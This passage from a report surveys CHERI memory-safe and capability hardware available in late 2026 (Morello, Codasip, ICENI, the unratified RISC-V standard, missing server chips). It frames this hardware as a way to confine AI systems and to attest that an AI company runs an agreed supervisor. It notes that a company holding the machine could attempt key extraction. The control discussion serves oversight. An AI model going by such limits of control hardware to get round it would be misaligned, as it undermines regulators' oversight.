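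Open hardware can help with the root of trust, the component that stores keys and checks the first software to run. OpenTitan is an open-source design for one. lowRISC has announced that the next version, Earl Grey 2, will support CHERI, according to a notice on the CHERI Alliance's page *AI Doesn’t Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries*.

If a government relies on attestation to confirm that an AI company is running an agreed supervisor, the company still has the machine in its own building and could take its time trying to extract the key or cause faults. CHERI's threat model leaves out this kind of attacker, so a regulator would need seals and inspections as well as signatures.

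### What anyone can buy or borrow in late 2026

Arm's Morello is still the most powerful CHERI processor built. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CHERI*, describe it as a four-core, 2.5 GHz prototype based on Arm's Neoverse N1 design. Arm made roughly a thousand chips for research laboratories, as part of a $225 million programme paid for by government, universities and industry. Some teams, including Faily's defence teams, got boards through funded projects. Researchers can run small models on a Morello board, but AI companies cannot order the boards in bulk.

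Codasip sells processor designs that other companies license and build into chips. Its 700 series includes a 64-bit CHERI core that can run a full operating system. Watson and colleagues describe it as handling up to two instructions at a time, in program order, which makes it much simpler than a large server core. Since April 2025, customers have been able to try the design on a development platform called Codasip Prime. Codasip (2025) describes the platform as "pre-silicon", meaning that it imitates a chip nobody has made yet. EnSilica, a British chipmaker, plans to use Codasip's cores in an off-the-shelf secure processor for defence, industry, cars and aircraft, according to the CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*. Cox (2026) reported in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*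 that Codasip announced the sale of its low-end processor business in April 2026 to concentrate on secure designs.

ICENI is the closest to an ordinary product. The first chips had come back from the factory by March 2026, and they run at up to 250 MHz. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reports that SCI designs and packages them in the UK and has them made in Germany, so even this small chip's supply chain spans two countries. SCI raised £5 million in September 2026 to increase production. According to company figures in Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026), SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million.

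SCI calls ICENI the world's first memory-safe chip, which is true only if Morello is excluded as a prototype. SCI Semiconductor's *ICENI* (2026) also claims that memory-safety flaws make up about 70% of reported security flaws in embedded software and that the chip eliminates the entire class. The flaws would still be in the software, but as in the FreeBSD case, the hardware turns an attempted takeover into a fault, and the device has to recover from it.

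Extra circuitry does not seem to be the main obstacle for chips this small. Orensanz Martinez reports that the Ibex core takes the equivalent of about 81,000 logic gates with conventional memory protection and 90,000 with CHERIoT, an increase of 11%. An AI operator could use such a chip to control a server's power or protect a key, but not to hold a large model, because its addresses are only 32 bits long.

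### The unfinished standard

Chipmakers have a reason to wait, because the RISC-V version of CHERI is not final. RISC-V is an instruction set that any company may use without paying for a licence. A final standard would let several companies sell CHERI chips that run the same software.

RISC-V International, which publishes the standard, originally planned to ratify CHERI by August 2025, according to its *CHERI Ratification Plan*. A year later, the draft was still unratified and in the "Stable" state, in which anything could still change but the organisation expects few changes. It still had to be frozen, pass a technical review and go out for public comment. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* lists no committee vote to freeze or ratify CHERI in 2026, up to late August. In a vote that closed on 1 July, members voted 20 to none, with three abstentions, to give the CHERI group another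 year.

The delay doesn't seem to reflect doubts about the basic idea. Moore (2026), in *CHERI is being standardised*, argues that the core mechanisms, including compressed bounds, memory safety and compartments, are ready, and that engineers know what compilers and operating systems need in order to support them. Moore is one of CHERI's designers, but existing hardware and working software support the argument.

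The draft treats sealed entry points as stable, but it lists two features that matter for confinement as experimental: support for hypervisors, and the more general instructions that seal and unseal capabilities under the control of another capability. RISC-V International says that nobody has fully prototyped these features and that they are not ready for ratification. Cloud companies depend on hypervisors, so a first standard without hypervisor support would suit small devices better than rented servers.

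SCI did not wait for the common standard. The CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of its own instruction set in November 2025 (CHERIoT, 2025) and plans to base version 2.0 on that standard, so early buyers may have to recompile their software later.

### Servers and accelerators

No server processor or AI accelerator with CHERI capabilities appears to be on sale as of early December 2026. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), the closest thing to a market survey, puts the supply of chips, including chips that can run Linux, first in an interim list of obstacles to adoption. The UK government paid for that study, and in July 2026 it offered £7.7 million for a centre to help move CHERI "from research to commercial readiness", in the words of the country's research funding body (UKRI, 2026).

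Some companies may be further along than they have said. Moore (2024) said that Google Research was publishing an open design for a machine-learning accelerator with CHERI, and that much other work was still confidential. Finney also lists chips that other companies are designing. An open accelerator design would be useful to researchers, but someone would still have to manufacture it, and a chip that could replace a datacentre GPU is a far larger undertaking than ICENI.

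Server operators can buy hardware memory tagging today, for example on AmpereOne, but it does not set a fixed limit on what hostile machine code can reach. To get that limit, an AI company would have to persuade a chipmaker to build a capability processor for servers, and then port its inference software to it.
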